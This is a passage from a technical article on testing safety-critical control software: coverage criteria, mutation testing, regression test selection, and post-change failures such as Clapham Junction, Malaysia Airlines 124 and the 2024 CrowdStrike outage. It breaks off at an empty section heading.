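|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not low | Not low | Not low | Off | Off | Stays off, correctly |
| Low | Low | Low | Off | Off | Starts, correctly |
| Low | Low | Not low | On | On | Stays off, correctly |
| Low | Not low | Low | On | On | Stays off, correctly |
| Not low | Low | Low | On | Off | Stays off, correctly |
| Not low | Not low | Not low | Off | On | Stays off, correctly |

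The tests miss the fault because, when the sensors are set separately, only a four-way combination triggers it, with two sensors low, M off and T on. Even a three-way set can miss it, since the 28 combinations that the program handles correctly include every setting of any three inputs. A four-way set always includes it and needs only 16 tests, no more than the engineers already had. One such set consists of every combination in which an even number of inputs are on, counting a low sensor as on.

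The number of conditions that tests need to combine depends on how many it takes to trigger real failures. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analyzed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for managing scientific data and compared them with earlier studies. In US recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of 109 software flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. Across all the software they reviewed, the maximum number of conditions needed to trigger a failure was between four and six.

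This suggests that testing all four-way to six-way combinations of input values could find nearly everything that exhaustive testing would find, with far fewer tests. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a system with 20 inputs and ten values each, for which exhaustive testing would take 10²⁰ tests. One tool covered all pairs of values in 180 tests, and about 20,000 tests might cover all four-way combinations.

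Those numbers are weaker evidence for protection logic than they appear. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls had enough detail to count the conditions. Faults with complicated triggers are harder to diagnose, so they may be more common among the other 233. Pairwise testing also did worse on some kinds of software. On a planning system for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, it detected over 80% of two classes of planning error but only about half of the bugs in the planner's engine and interfaces. Across various studies, pairwise testing could identify between 50% and 97% of faults (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009).

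The data set closest to protection logic came from an aircraft collision-avoidance module, but its errors were seeded rather than natural, as Kuhn notes in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*. Kuhn and colleagues warned in 2004 that the method might work less well for real-time software, where failures can depend on the order of events.

### Testing the tests with deliberate faults

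Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects small, deliberately introduced faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one change, such as "or" in place of "and". A test set kills a mutant if at least one test gives a different result on the mutant than on the original program. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants that the tests kill. Testers try to exclude equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original program, but no algorithm can identify them all.

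One mutant of the faulty pump program leaves out "and not T", which turns it back into the correct program. The 16 old tests give identical results on both versions, so the mutant survives, which shows that none of the tests depend on T. To kill the mutant, the tester needs a test with V on, M off and T on, and has to find out what the pump should do in test mode before writing down the expected result.

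Real faults are often more complicated than a single changed operator. Mutation testing relies on the coupling effect, the assumption that tests good enough to detect simple faults will usually detect complex ones too. *Analysis of coupling effect hypothesis for function block diagram programs* (Liu, Jee and Bae, 2020) checked this assumption by making several changes at once to a control program. The assumption held, but the study covered only one program.

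### Coverage for function block diagrams

Engineers often design protection logic as a function block diagram, in which lines carry signals between blocks such as AND, OR and timers. A code generator then turns the diagram into software. The generated code tends to run from top to bottom on every cycle, so statement coverage is a poor measure of whether each signal affected the result. Lahtinen (2016) writes in *Supporting structure-based test design using model checking* that structural tests of such code are not effective at finding mistakes in the diagram.

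South Korean researchers therefore defined coverage on the diagram itself. In *A data flow-based structural testing technique for FBD programs* (2009), Jee, Yoo, Cha and Bae proposed three criteria, which follow the path of each signal through the blocks to an output. Lahtinen later made the definitions more precise:

- Basic coverage requires that, for every path, some test puts the other inputs in a state where the signal at the start of the path controls the output.
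- Input condition coverage requires the same, with the signal at the start of the path both on and off.
- Complex condition coverage requires every signal along the path to be both on and off while the path controls the output.

If V is treated as an input, one test achieves basic coverage of the pump logic. With V on and both M and T off, changing any of the three would stop the pump, so all three paths control the output. That test passes despite the fault. Input condition coverage needs the same four tests as MC/DC, including the one that reveals the fault.

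Jee and Yoo's group applied the criteria to test cases that professional testers had written by hand for a real reactor protection system, and found that many aspects of the logic were insufficiently tested. *Automated Test Coverage Measurement for Reactor Protection System Software* (Jee, Kim and Cha, 2010) describes a tool that marks the untested paths on the diagram. The paper's case study used tests by domain experts and found similar gaps.

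An untested path may contain no fault, so these results do not show how many faults the engineers had missed. In *Automated test case generation for FBD programs implementing reactor protection system software*, Jee, Shin and colleagues (2014) tried the tests on known faults in the kind of software that shuts down reactors. Test sets that their tool generated to satisfy the coverage criteria detected at least 82% of the faults, while the engineers' manual tests detected about 35%. This was one case study, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other plants.

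In *Empirical evaluation on FBD model-based test coverage criteria using mutation analysis*, Shin (2012) introduced 481 faults into five industrial diagrams and generated 1,500 test sets. Even the test sets for complex condition coverage detected at most 94.4% of the faults, and those for all three criteria were poor at detecting wrong constants. This weakness matters for protection logic because setpoints are constants. If the pump should start at a water level of 30% but someone enters 28%, tests at 10% and 60% exercise the comparison both ways and pass. Only a level between 28% and 30% exposes the error. Engineers need separate tests close to the setpoint, whatever the coverage figure.

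Stricter criteria can also add a lot of work for little benefit. Lahtinen generated tests for nine invented diagrams and eleven based on industrial designs. The tests for basic coverage killed 90% of the mutants on average, and those for input condition coverage killed 95%. The tests for complex condition coverage killed no more mutants than those for input condition coverage on any diagram. On the largest diagram, complex condition coverage raised the number of items to cover from 13,544 to 100,968, and the time to generate the tests from 24 minutes to over two and a half hours.

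In that diagram, 97% of the 13,544 items were impossible for any test to satisfy, mostly because the manufacturer's blocks had inputs that could not affect some of their outputs. A report of "100% coverage" would therefore refer only to the remaining 412. Lahtinen suggests that some impossible items may point to defects in the design, so it is worth finding out why an item is impossible before removing it from the list.

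In *An Empirical Evaluation of System-Level Test Effectiveness for Safety-Critical Software*, Zafar, Afzal and Enoiu (2023) compared manual and generated tests on a fire-detection function in Alstom's train control software. They made 50 mutants of its function block diagram and ran the tests on simulated trains. One test set came from an Alstom tester, and the others came from combinatorial tools and a model-based tool that takes random paths through a model of the system's states.

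| Test set | Number of tests | Mutants killed | MC/DC coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 17 | 86% | 79% |
| Two-way combinations | 10 | 82% | 59% |
| Three-way combinations | 22 | 90% | 76% |
| Four-way combinations | 50 | 90% | 80% |
| Model-based | 150, of which 39 were different | 88% | 88% |

The 17 manual tests did much better here than the manual tests in the Korean study, and were nearly as effective as much larger sets. Alstom's testers work from requirements and choose values near boundaries, which may explain some of the difference. The mutants are also a different kind of evidence from the known faults in the reactor software.

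Zafar and colleagues report a generally positive relationship between MC/DC coverage and mutants killed. This relationship depends mostly on the two-way test set, which had the lowest coverage and killed the fewest mutants. Among the other four sets, higher coverage did not go with more mutants killed. The study's coverage figure is also more lenient than the strict definition of MC/DC because it averages four percentages, including the percentage of decisions that took both outcomes.

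### Faults that a full score can hide

Structural coverage measures the code that exists, so it cannot reveal code that a programmer forgot to write. Suppose the programmer leaves out the maintenance switch and writes only "start = V". Two tests, one with V on and one with V off, satisfy every structural criterion, including MC/DC. Both pass if the switch is off during testing, but the pump could start while somebody is working on it. Checking that every requirement has a test would catch this, but only if somebody had written the requirement down.

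Tools that generate tests from a design have a related problem, because they take the expected results from the same design. Given a diagram with the test-mode fault, such a tool would produce a test with V on, M off and T on, and list "no start" as the expected result. Lahtinen acknowledges this and suggests that a person check the generated tests, since building an automatic oracle for an arbitrary system is very difficult. That check takes time, which reduces the advantage of generating tests automatically.

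Tests can also miss timing faults. Lahtinen designed his criteria to account for delays, but tests meeting even the stricter two killed only 84% of the mutants that replaced one type of timer with another, compared with over 97% for each other type of mutant. In the Alstom study, none of the five test sets killed any of the timer-replacement mutants, though they killed all the mutants with wrong values, a category that included changes to a timer's length. A test that checks only the settled output may not distinguish a timer that delays the start of a signal from one that delays its end by the same amount. Zafar and colleagues concluded that engineers need special timing tests that control the system's starting state and how quickly it enters the next one.

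A test can also count toward coverage when its effect never reaches an output. Suppose the pump has its latch again, and a technician runs MC/DC test 4 straight after test 1. The start decision wrongly comes out as "no", and a coverage tool records that T has changed the decision. But the latch is still holding the pump on from test 1, so the pump appears to respond correctly. All four tests pass, with full MC/DC coverage. Measuring whether a signal reaches the output, as the function block criteria do, reduces this problem, but the technician still needs to reset the latch between tests.

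Mutation scores can also leave out masked faults. Zafar and colleagues inserted an extra block that changed a value inside the program but not its output. No test set detected the fault, so they examined it, classed it as equivalent and excluded it. That was reasonable for the program as it stood, but the fault could affect the output if a later modification removed whatever was masking it.

### Does higher coverage mean finding more faults?

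Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested whether coverage predicts how well tests find faults, using five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 sets of 3 to 3,000 tests at random from the developers' own tests and measured how many mutants (copies of the program with a small deliberate fault) each set detected. Sets with higher coverage detected more mutants, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and mutants detected fell to between low and moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted detection no better than simple ones.

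Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding neglected parts of a program but makes a poor target. A 2021 post on the blog It Will Never Work in Theory, *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, went further, concluding that the number of tests has most of the predictive value. If that held for protection logic, engineers could stop measuring coverage and run more tests instead.

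In *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), from the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues asked a different question and got results that seemed to contradict this. They compared a large number of open-source projects, using each project's whole test set. Statement coverage predicted the share of mutants killed better than the other kinds of coverage they tried, and adding the number of tests to their model did not improve it. Their comparison is closer to the situation of a developer, who usually has one set of tests to judge and rarely has a thousand random sets of equal size to choose from.

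Gopinath and Holmes, who had been on opposite sides of the disagreement, later joined a group that tried to resolve it. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers should not hold the number of tests fixed in this way, because doing so excludes the usual way developers raise coverage, which is to add tests. Using 231 real faults instead of mutants, the group found that test sets with higher coverage were more likely to detect a fault and were also larger.

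None of these Java programs was protection logic, and Inozemtseva and Holmes did not measure MC/DC. They also treated every mutant that the developers' full test set missed as equivalent, which for one program meant 35% of the mutants. Some of those were probably real faults that the tests missed. Shin, Jee and Bae (2016) provide closer evidence in *Comprehensive analysis of FBD test coverage criteria using mutants*. They generated test sets with 0 to 100% coverage of function block diagrams. Fault detection rose with coverage, and the sets designed for coverage were more effective and efficient than random ones.

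The pump example shows why counting tests is not enough. The 16 old tests cannot find the fault in test mode. Sixteen random combinations miss it about 12% of the time, and the 16 tests of the four-way set always trigger it.

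## Choosing which tests to repeat after a change

Engineers usually have tests from earlier versions, sometimes thousands, and rarely write a whole new set after a change. They have to decide which tests to repeat and what those tests don't cover.

### The procedure

Suppose the controller of a steam boiler reads the pressure every tenth of a second, averages the last four readings, and shuts the gas valve if the average is above 10 bar. Electrical noise keeps causing needless shutdowns, so the engineers change the program to average eight readings. They then go through these steps:

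1. Describe the change. The engineers list every difference between the versions, including settings, wiring and compiler options, and write down what should now behave differently.
2. Trace what the change can affect.
3. Select old tests to repeat, and correct or discard any that are out of date. If the pressure jumps from 8 to 12 bar, the average of four readings passes 10 bar on the third new reading, while the average of eight passes it on the fifth. A test that expects a shutdown on the third reading no longer matches the requirements.
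4. Write tests for the new behavior. For example, three stray readings of 12 bar among readings of 8 bar used to shut the boiler down and now should not.
5. Run the old and new tests.
6. Judge each difference from the old results. It may be an intended effect, a new fault or a mistake in the old test.

The list from step 1 matters again in step 6, because a tester who sees an unexpected result can easily persuade themselves that the change was meant to cause it. Rothermel and Harrold (1996), in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*, describe a similar procedure and add that testers should finish by updating the test set and the record of what each test ran. The next selection depends on that record.

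### Tracing what a change can affect

Impact analysis means identifying which parts of a system a modification can affect. An engineer usually begins with control flow, the order in which parts of the program run and call one another. If the boiler's start-up sequence calls the same averaging routine before lighting the burner, start-up needs retesting too. The engineer also follows the data flow, the path values take through the program. The average pressure is used in the shutdown decision and may also go to the operators' display. Software tools can trace much of this from the source code.

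Effects that spread through shared memory are harder to trace. If the program now stores eight pressure readings instead of four and the programmer forgets to reserve the extra space, the added readings may overwrite a neighbouring value, such as the time left for a fan to clear gas from the furnace before ignition. The fan's code hasn't changed and doesn't use the pressure, so an engineer following calls and values would see no reason to retest it.

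The change also delays the shutdown after the jump to 12 bar by two-tenths of a second. The longer calculation slightly lengthens each cycle of the program. If the controller has a watchdog, a circuit that restarts the processor when a cycle takes too long, a change to the averaging could cause restarts that look like a hardware problem.

Tools can miss even ordinary calls if a program chooses which routine to call while it is running. *Names Are All You Need* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2026) cites a comparison on 50 Python projects. A leading tool for tracing calls failed completely on 11 of them. On the other 39, it found only 49% of the calls that researchers observed when the programs ran. Python is hard to trace because so much is decided at run time. Calls in control programs are usually easier to trace, but these programs depend more on timing and hardware.

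### Safe selection on a small flow graph

A selection method is safe, in Rothermel and Harrold's sense, if it keeps every old test that could reveal a fault in the changed program. No method can pick out exactly those tests for every program. Safe methods therefore keep a larger group that is certain to include them, such as all the tests whose path through the program has changed.

*A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) describes an algorithm that chooses which tests to repeat by comparing control flow graphs, diagrams in which arrows join each statement to the statements that can run next. Testers first record which arrows each test follows in the old program. The algorithm then follows the old and new graphs together from the start. When matching arrows lead to different statements, it stops following that path and selects every test that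 followed that arrow in the old program.

One example is a small program that averages the numbers in a file and reports an error if it finds a negative number. It has three tests: an empty file, a file containing −1, and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. A programmer adds a statement to the part that handles negative numbers and mistakenly deletes a statement from the part that handles valid numbers.

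| Point in the program | Next statement in the two versions | Old tests that went this way | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No numbers left to read | Same | Empty file; 1, 2, 3 | None |
| Number is negative | Different, because of the added statement | −1 | −1 |
| Partway through handling a valid number | Different, because of the deleted statement | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

The algorithm selects two tests and leaves out the empty-file test. This is safe because both versions run the same statements in the same order on an empty file, so they must give the same result. If the programmer had instead added a check at the beginning, every test would have reached it and the algorithm would have selected all three.

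### What has to stay the same

Rothermel and Harrold proved that the method is safe under three assumptions: the old program gave the correct result on every old test, testers can recognize tests that are out of date, and everything except the program's code that could influence the result is the same as when testers ran the old version. They call the third assumption controlled regression testing.

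An algorithm that selects tests by finding changed statements assumes that unchanged source code will behave as it did before. A new compiler can break this assumption because it may translate any statement differently. So can a new processor, which may have less memory or finish two tasks in a different order. In both cases the source code is identical, so the algorithm selects no tests.

A new sensor can cause a problem that even a full rerun misses. Suppose the boiler's old pressure sensor sent a number from 0 to 1,000 for pressures from 0 to 20 bar, and the program shuts the gas valve above 500, or 10 bar. The replacement uses the same numbers for 0 to 25 bar, so 500 now means 12.5 bar. If testers feed the program simulated readings of 490 and 510, it responds exactly as before and every old test passes. They would have to apply real pressure to the new sensor to find the mistake.

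The three other safe methods that Rothermel and Harrold knew of relied on the same assumptions. Rothermel and Harrold accepted that time-dependent programs and interactions with the outside world can make controlled testing difficult, but they did not think this made the assumption of controlled testing useless. They pointed out that it is unclear whether testers who cannot reproduce a timing effect can be sure of testing it at all.

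A safe selection can also reveal only the faults that the old tests can reveal. If there are no old tests, selecting nothing is safe by this definition. When the programmer added a test mode to the backup pump, a safe method would have selected all 16 old tests, and all of them would have passed. Rothermel and Harrold's algorithm does not find the parts of a program that need new tests, which they treat as a separate problem.

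### Selection, minimization and prioritization

Safe selection keeps every test that the change might affect. Minimization keeps as few tests as possible while still exercising each changed part, so it may keep one test where safe selection keeps a thousand. Prioritization keeps all the tests but puts the most useful first, so testers find faults sooner and miss fewer if they run out of time.

The savings from test selection vary a lot. Rothermel and Harrold tried their method on seven C programs of 141 to 512 lines and one of 49,316 lines, which was part of an internet game. Wang and colleagues compared three methods on 500 changes to ten Python projects. Their own method, NameRTS, assumes that a name could refer to anything in the program with that name, then rules out some of the unlikely matches. The other two trace dependencies between whole files.

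| Method | Programs | Tests skipped, on average | Changes for which it kept every affected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothermel and Harrold | Seven small C programs | 44% | All, under the three assumptions |
| Rothermel and Harrold | One larger C program | 95% | All, under the three assumptions |
| NameRTS | Ten Python projects | 70% of test files | 99.6% |
| BabelRTS | Same projects | About 28% of test files | 76.6% |
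| EkstaP, designed to be safe | Same projects | About 7% of test files | Not reported as a percentage |

Even for a single program, the saving depends on what has changed. For one of the small C programs, Rothermel and Harrold's method selected only 52 tests after one modification and all 5,542 after another.

That program also shows how much minimization can lose. In one faulty version, 1,012 tests reached changed code and 302 of them revealed the fault, so a single test kept at random would have had a 29.8% chance of revealing it. In another version, 4,658 tests reached the change but only three revealed the fault, so the chance was 0.064%. A tester would have had to keep about 960 tests for an even chance of including at least one of the three. Researchers had planted these faults and chosen ones that were neither very easy nor very hard to detect, so the exact odds don't apply to software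 in general. But they are a good reason not to assume that all tests of a changed part are equally good at finding faults.

### When old tests stop being adequate

A change can make a test set inadequate even if every test in it is still correct. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, proposed eight axioms for criteria that judge tests by a program's code. Four of them concern whether tests adequate for one program are also adequate for a related one.

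Under the axiom of antiextensionality, two programs that do the same thing may need different tests. If a programmer replaces a formula with a table of 100 values, three tests that ran every statement in the formula will check only three entries in the table. Under the general multiple change axiom, programs with the same structure may also need different tests. For example, tests at 290 and 310 degrees check an alarm that sounds above 300, but if engineers raise the limit to 350, neither test triggers the alarm.

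Antidecomposition means that tests adequate for a whole program may be inadequate for one of its parts. Weyuker's example is a sorting routine inside a program that only gives it sorted lists. Even testing the program exhaustively would not show that the routine can sort. If a later change elsewhere in the program sends it an unsorted list, the routine may fail, even though nobody has changed its code and it has passed its tests for years.

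Anticomposition means that adequate tests of the parts may be inadequate for the whole. Suppose one part of a level-crossing program sets the warning time to 20 seconds for a narrow road or 40 for a wide one, and the next part doubles it in icy weather. Testers try a wide road in dry weather and a narrow road in ice. Each test gives 40 seconds, and together they cover both outcomes of each part. But they miss the failure on a wide road in ice, where the warning should last 80 seconds and the timer can count only to 60.

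The two tests would give this program 100% branch coverage, also called decision coverage. Weyuker found that statement and branch coverage both violate the anticomposition axiom, because tests that satisfy them for each part also satisfy them for the parts joined in sequence. Path coverage would require a test of every route through the program, including the one for a wide road in ice.

Kaiser and Perry (1988), in *INFUSE Test Management*, applied the axioms to object-oriented programming, in which programmers create new components that inherit routines from existing ones. They concluded that testers must usually retest inherited code in each new setting, although they had expected less retesting because the code had already passed its tests. In one of their examples, a component that manages windows has a routine that blanks the screen. A new component inherits this routine and adds another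 that puts a picture in the background. Both routines can pass their own tests, but running the inherited one after the picture appears will erase the picture.

Kaiser and Perry made an exception for additions that do not interact with the inherited code in either direction. The decision then depends on impact analysis again, since someone has to establish that there is no interaction. The axioms do not determine whether a particular change qualifies, because each implies only that the old tests are not enough for some programs. They rule out reusing test results automatically without proving that every reuse needs a full retest.

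### Factories and embedded controllers

Most selection research concerns ordinary software with automated tests, but control engineers often have to test a complete machine, and much of that work is manual. In *System regression test prioritization in factory automation*, Ulewicz and Vogel-Heuser (2016) reported that testers of changed production systems worked under high time pressure and chose and ran their regression tests entirely by hand. Their method links each system test to the code it runs, which helps testers decide what to run first after a change. They developed the approach for industrial use in *Industrially Applicable System Regression Test Prioritization in Production Automation* (2022).

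Land, Cha and Vogel-Heuser (2019) warn in *An approach to efficient test scheduling for automated production systems* that when time is limited, there is a high risk that testers will miss important tests while spending time on redundant ones. Time can also be short for embedded systems, even when the tests are automated. *Automated System-Level Software Testing of Industrial Networked Embedded Systems* (2021), a thesis, describes organizations that run tests on real devices every night and find that the night is too short.

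Methods that compare source code do not work for parts whose code the engineers do not have. For hardware and suppliers' components, *Supporting the Regression Test of Multi Variant Systems* (2016) uses other information, such as which tests have found faults before and which requirements each test checks. Past results are a weak guide for protection logic, though, because a test of a rare emergency may never have failed, and a ranking based on past faults would put it near the end.

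Prioritization can also go wrong by treating all faults alike. Most earlier research ignored differences in severity, according to *Severity Aware Prioritization of System Level Regression Tests in Automotive Software* (2023). A test order that quickly finds ten faulty warning lights could leave a brake failure until last, and testers who run out of time would miss it.

### Language models that choose and write tests

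Most AI coding agents use a language model to choose which tests are relevant after changing a program, according to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025). Agentless, for example, records which tests pass before a repair, uses a model to select those related to the edited code, and rejects the repair if any of the selected tests now fail. The survey calls this unsound because the selection relies on the model's judgment instead of dependency analysis. The agent can miss a fault if the model leaves out a relevant test, or reject a good repair if the model includes an irrelevant one.

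Test selection only chooses among existing tests. Language models can write new ones, but they often take the expected results from the code being tested. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied this on 145 past changes to three Python projects. They planted faults that the projects' own tests missed, then gave a model the old code and the faulty new code and asked it for tests. Between 8% and 17% of the resulting tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code.

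Charoosaei and colleagues call a test fault-enforcing if it fails when somebody repairs a fault, which makes the repair look like a regression. After several more changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of these tests still enforced their faults. The experiment simulated developers who accept tests without checking them, so it does not show how well models do when an engineer supplies the expected results from the requirements.

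Test results also need to be judged differently for software that contains a language model. *CASPER* (2026) points out that one failed test does not reliably indicate a fault in such a system, so it prioritizes groups of test cases, called slices, according to what has changed.

### Is it better to rerun everything?

The main argument for rerunning every test is that it doesn't depend on anyone tracing the change correctly. If the boiler's extra pressure readings overwrite the fan's timer, an old test of the fan could reveal the fault, but a selection based on calls and values would leave that test out. Rerunning every test is also the natural choice after switching to a new compiler or processor, because any part of the program might behave differently. NASA's rule of repeating every safety test avoids relying on impact analysis where a mistake would do the most harm.

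Selecting tests saves money only if it costs less than running the tests left out. On the small C programs, Rothermel and Harrold's method saved between 28 seconds and about nine minutes, which would hardly justify any added risk in protection software. On the larger program it saved around five hours, but the full run took only about six, so a team could have run all the tests overnight. The saving would matter more if people had to check the results by hand.

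Rerunning every test is expensive for large software projects. Wang and colleagues cite research in which building and testing software took 91.2% of the computing time on GitHub Actions, a service that runs such jobs automatically. In another study they cite, only about 8% to 17% of tests were relevant to a typical change. Tests on real equipment are even more expensive because they can require a shutdown and wear out parts, as happened to the relays at Turkey Point. Repeating irrelevant tests also takes time that engineers could spend testing the new behavior, which a full rerun does not cover.

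Where a full run is practical, a reasonable compromise is to run the selected tests after each edit and the whole set before release. The full run also checks the impact analysis. If a test fails in a part that the engineers had marked as unaffected, they may have missed a dependency, and they should look for it before repairing the fault.

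## Changes that passed testing and failed in service

Two government agencies have counted how often failures in service began with a change. Their results look very different, mostly because the agencies counted different things.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) attributes 242 of the 3,140 medical device recalls it analyzed between 1992 and 1998 (7.7%) to software failures. In 192 of those 242 (79%), the manufacturer had introduced the defect while changing software that was already in distribution.

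*Out of control* (2003), published by the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), shows how people could have prevented real incidents involving industrial control systems. FMLink's trade news item *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* lists the stage at which the primary cause of 34 incidents arose. The last column of the table converts the percentages into numbers of incidents.

| Stage | Share | Incidents |
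|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

With only seven incidents out of 34, the true share for later changes could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 38%, even if the sample were random. It probably wasn't, because HSE wanted instructive examples for a booklet meant to raise awareness.

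The FDA's 79% is a share of software recalls, while HSE's 20% is a share of all incidents, including those caused by mistakes in operation and maintenance. Software changes account for about 6% of all 3,140 recalls. HSE also gave each incident one primary cause, so it may have counted a badly specified change under specification rather than under changes.

Both counts are old. The FDA's ends in 1998, and HSE has kept the same analysis since 1995, though it considers the lessons still valid. Neither count shows what engineers tested after each change, so that information has to come from individual cases.

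### Clapham Junction, 1988

A railway signal should turn red when a train occupies the section of track ahead. In relay signalling, the train switches a relay, which cuts the current that keeps the signal clear.

In 1988 British Rail was replacing the signalling on the lines into London's Waterloo station. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989) describes how a technician rewired the circuit for one new signal on Sunday, November 27. The new wiring added a relay to the circuit so that a train on one more section of track would turn the signal red. The old wire bypassed that relay, and the technician should have disconnected it at both ends. Instead, he left one end attached to a fuse and pushed the other aside without cutting it back or taping it. If the bare end touched its old terminal, the signal could stay clear with a train on that section.

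The acting test engineer did a functional test, operating the equipment and checking its response. The loose end wasn't touching the terminal at the time, so the fault had no effect, and the signal went into service.

British Rail's instructions also called for a wire count, in which someone other than the installer compares the wires on each terminal with the wiring diagram. A wire count would have revealed two wires on the fuse where the diagram had one, but nobody did one. The supervisor spent the day working on the track and never entered the relay room. The test engineer had not done a wire count in at least ten years and thought it was the installers' job. He still signed a certificate stating that the testing had followed the instruction. His predecessor, who had drafted the certificate, had only glanced through the instruction, and Hidden concluded that the predecessor would have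 left out the wire count too.

Two weeks later, the same technician replaced a neighbouring relay with another of the same type. The relays were slightly larger than a car battery, and moving them disturbed the wires around them. The bare end of the wire moved back to its old terminal. British Rail classed the job as "like for like", which did not require a test engineer.

The next morning, a crowded commuter train passed signals that allowed it to proceed and ran into the back of a stationary train in a cutting, then struck a third train. The accident killed 35 people and injured nearly 500.

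The two changes needed different checks. After the first, the circuit worked correctly as long as the wire stayed where it was, so it could have passed even a perfect functional test. Somebody had to inspect the wiring. After the second, the fault was active, and testing the signal with the additional section occupied would have revealed it. But an engineer who used the drawings to decide what to retest might not have thought of that signal, because the drawings were correct and so did not show the leftover wire.

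A later accident at Waterloo had some of the same features. *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), found that wiring was added without the safeguards in the signalling testing standards and was still there when the line reopened. RAIB was concerned that the industry was forgetting the lessons of Clapham.

### Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, 2005

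On August 1, 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur was climbing through about 38,000 feet when its display showed that it was close to flying both too fast and too slowly. The nose pitched up, the plane climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and returned safely to Perth.

The false readings came from a unit that measures the aircraft's motion and supplies the results to the flight computers and autopilot. It has six accelerometers, and its software is supposed to ignore any that fail. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) sets out the sequence that defeated it:

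1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed and began to give falsely high readings. The software stopped using it.
2. The unit lost power and restarted, as it did whenever the crew or technicians shut down the aircraft's electrical system. The failure was on record in the maintenance computer, but the software did not check that record when it started.
3. In August 2005, accelerometer 6 failed. The software correctly excluded it but brought accelerometer 5 back into the calculation for the flight controls.

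The error had been in the software since its original certification. In version -03, other functions happened to suppress its effect. The manufacturer revised those functions in version -04, released in December 1998, to make the units easier to repair, and this exposed the error. The error remained in every later version up to -07, which was on the aircraft in 2005.

The aircraft and equipment manufacturers had checked all the features of the unit's navigation software during certification. But neither the test requirements nor the tests included a sequence in which one accelerometer failed with a high reading, the unit restarted, and a second failure occurred while the first accelerometer was still giving high readings. Rerunning the certification tests on version -04 would therefore not have found the problem.

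Restarts were routine, and the unit's designers intended it to keep flying with a failed part so that airlines could postpone repairs. Boeing told the investigators that, after a first internal failure, airlines decided whether to remove a unit on economic grounds, not safety grounds. The high reading was unusual, since most failed accelerometers give zero. The manufacturer found four other units in which two accelerometers had failed but no reports of false output from any of them, so even a double failure in service could look like evidence that the software worked.

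Testing such sequences systematically would have taken only 240 tests, leaving out the exact size and timing of the false readings. Two of six accelerometers can fail in 30 different orders, each failed accelerometer can read high or zero, and the unit may or may not restart between the failures. These 240 sequences include the pattern that caused the upset.

As another safeguard, Boeing had designed the flight computer to choose the middle of several values for some measurements, which would limit the effect of false data from the unit. Analysis and testing during development had also wrongly indicated that the unit could not produce such data, so the function seemed unnecessary. Boeing kept it anyway, and it made the upset less severe.

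Four weeks after the flight, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered 777 operators to go back to version -03, which contained the error but also the functions that suppressed it. In November 2005, Boeing told operators to install version -08, which removed the error. This time the manufacturer included several internal failures followed by a restart in its tests and checked all the outputs. It also reviewed the software with additional analytical tools and found no other problem of this type.

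### The CrowdStrike update, 2024

CrowdStrike makes software that detects and blocks attacks on computers. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The company often sends out new detection rules, which it treats as configuration data, so it can add a rule without changing the program.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. Its definition had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The mismatch did no harm as long as the last field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the program then did not try to read the missing value.

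CrowdStrike's 12 automated tests for the new rule type all had a wildcard in that field. The company chose the tests to represent how customers would use the rules, and ran them on every supported version of Windows. It also stress-tested the rule type with a rule designed to match any possible value. The first few rules it released to customers had the same wildcard and worked properly, which seemed to be further evidence that the program was sound.

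On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator approved them because it used the same definition, which specified 21 values. Computers that received the update crashed when they tried to read the 21st value, which was past the end of the list in invalid memory. The company had not first tried the rules on a small group of customers' machines. By July 29, about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

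The validator added little protection because it was built on the same mistaken assumption. It checked whether the rules matched the definition, but not whether the program could run them.

The crash required only a value other than a wildcard in one field, not a rare combination or precise timing. Two tests could have covered both possibilities for every field, one with 21 wildcards and one with 21 specific values. The second would have caused the crash, provided the program reached the last comparison. Testing on more versions of Windows could not make up for never varying that field.

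CrowdStrike now tests each field with a specific value. It also tests every new rule before release, whereas it previously relied on its test of the first rule of each type. Other measures guard against errors that tests may still miss. A tool checks the number of fields when engineers build the program, and the program checks the length of the list before reading from it. New rules go to small groups of computers first, so the company can stop a bad update before it reaches everyone.

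### The Airbus A320 update, 2025

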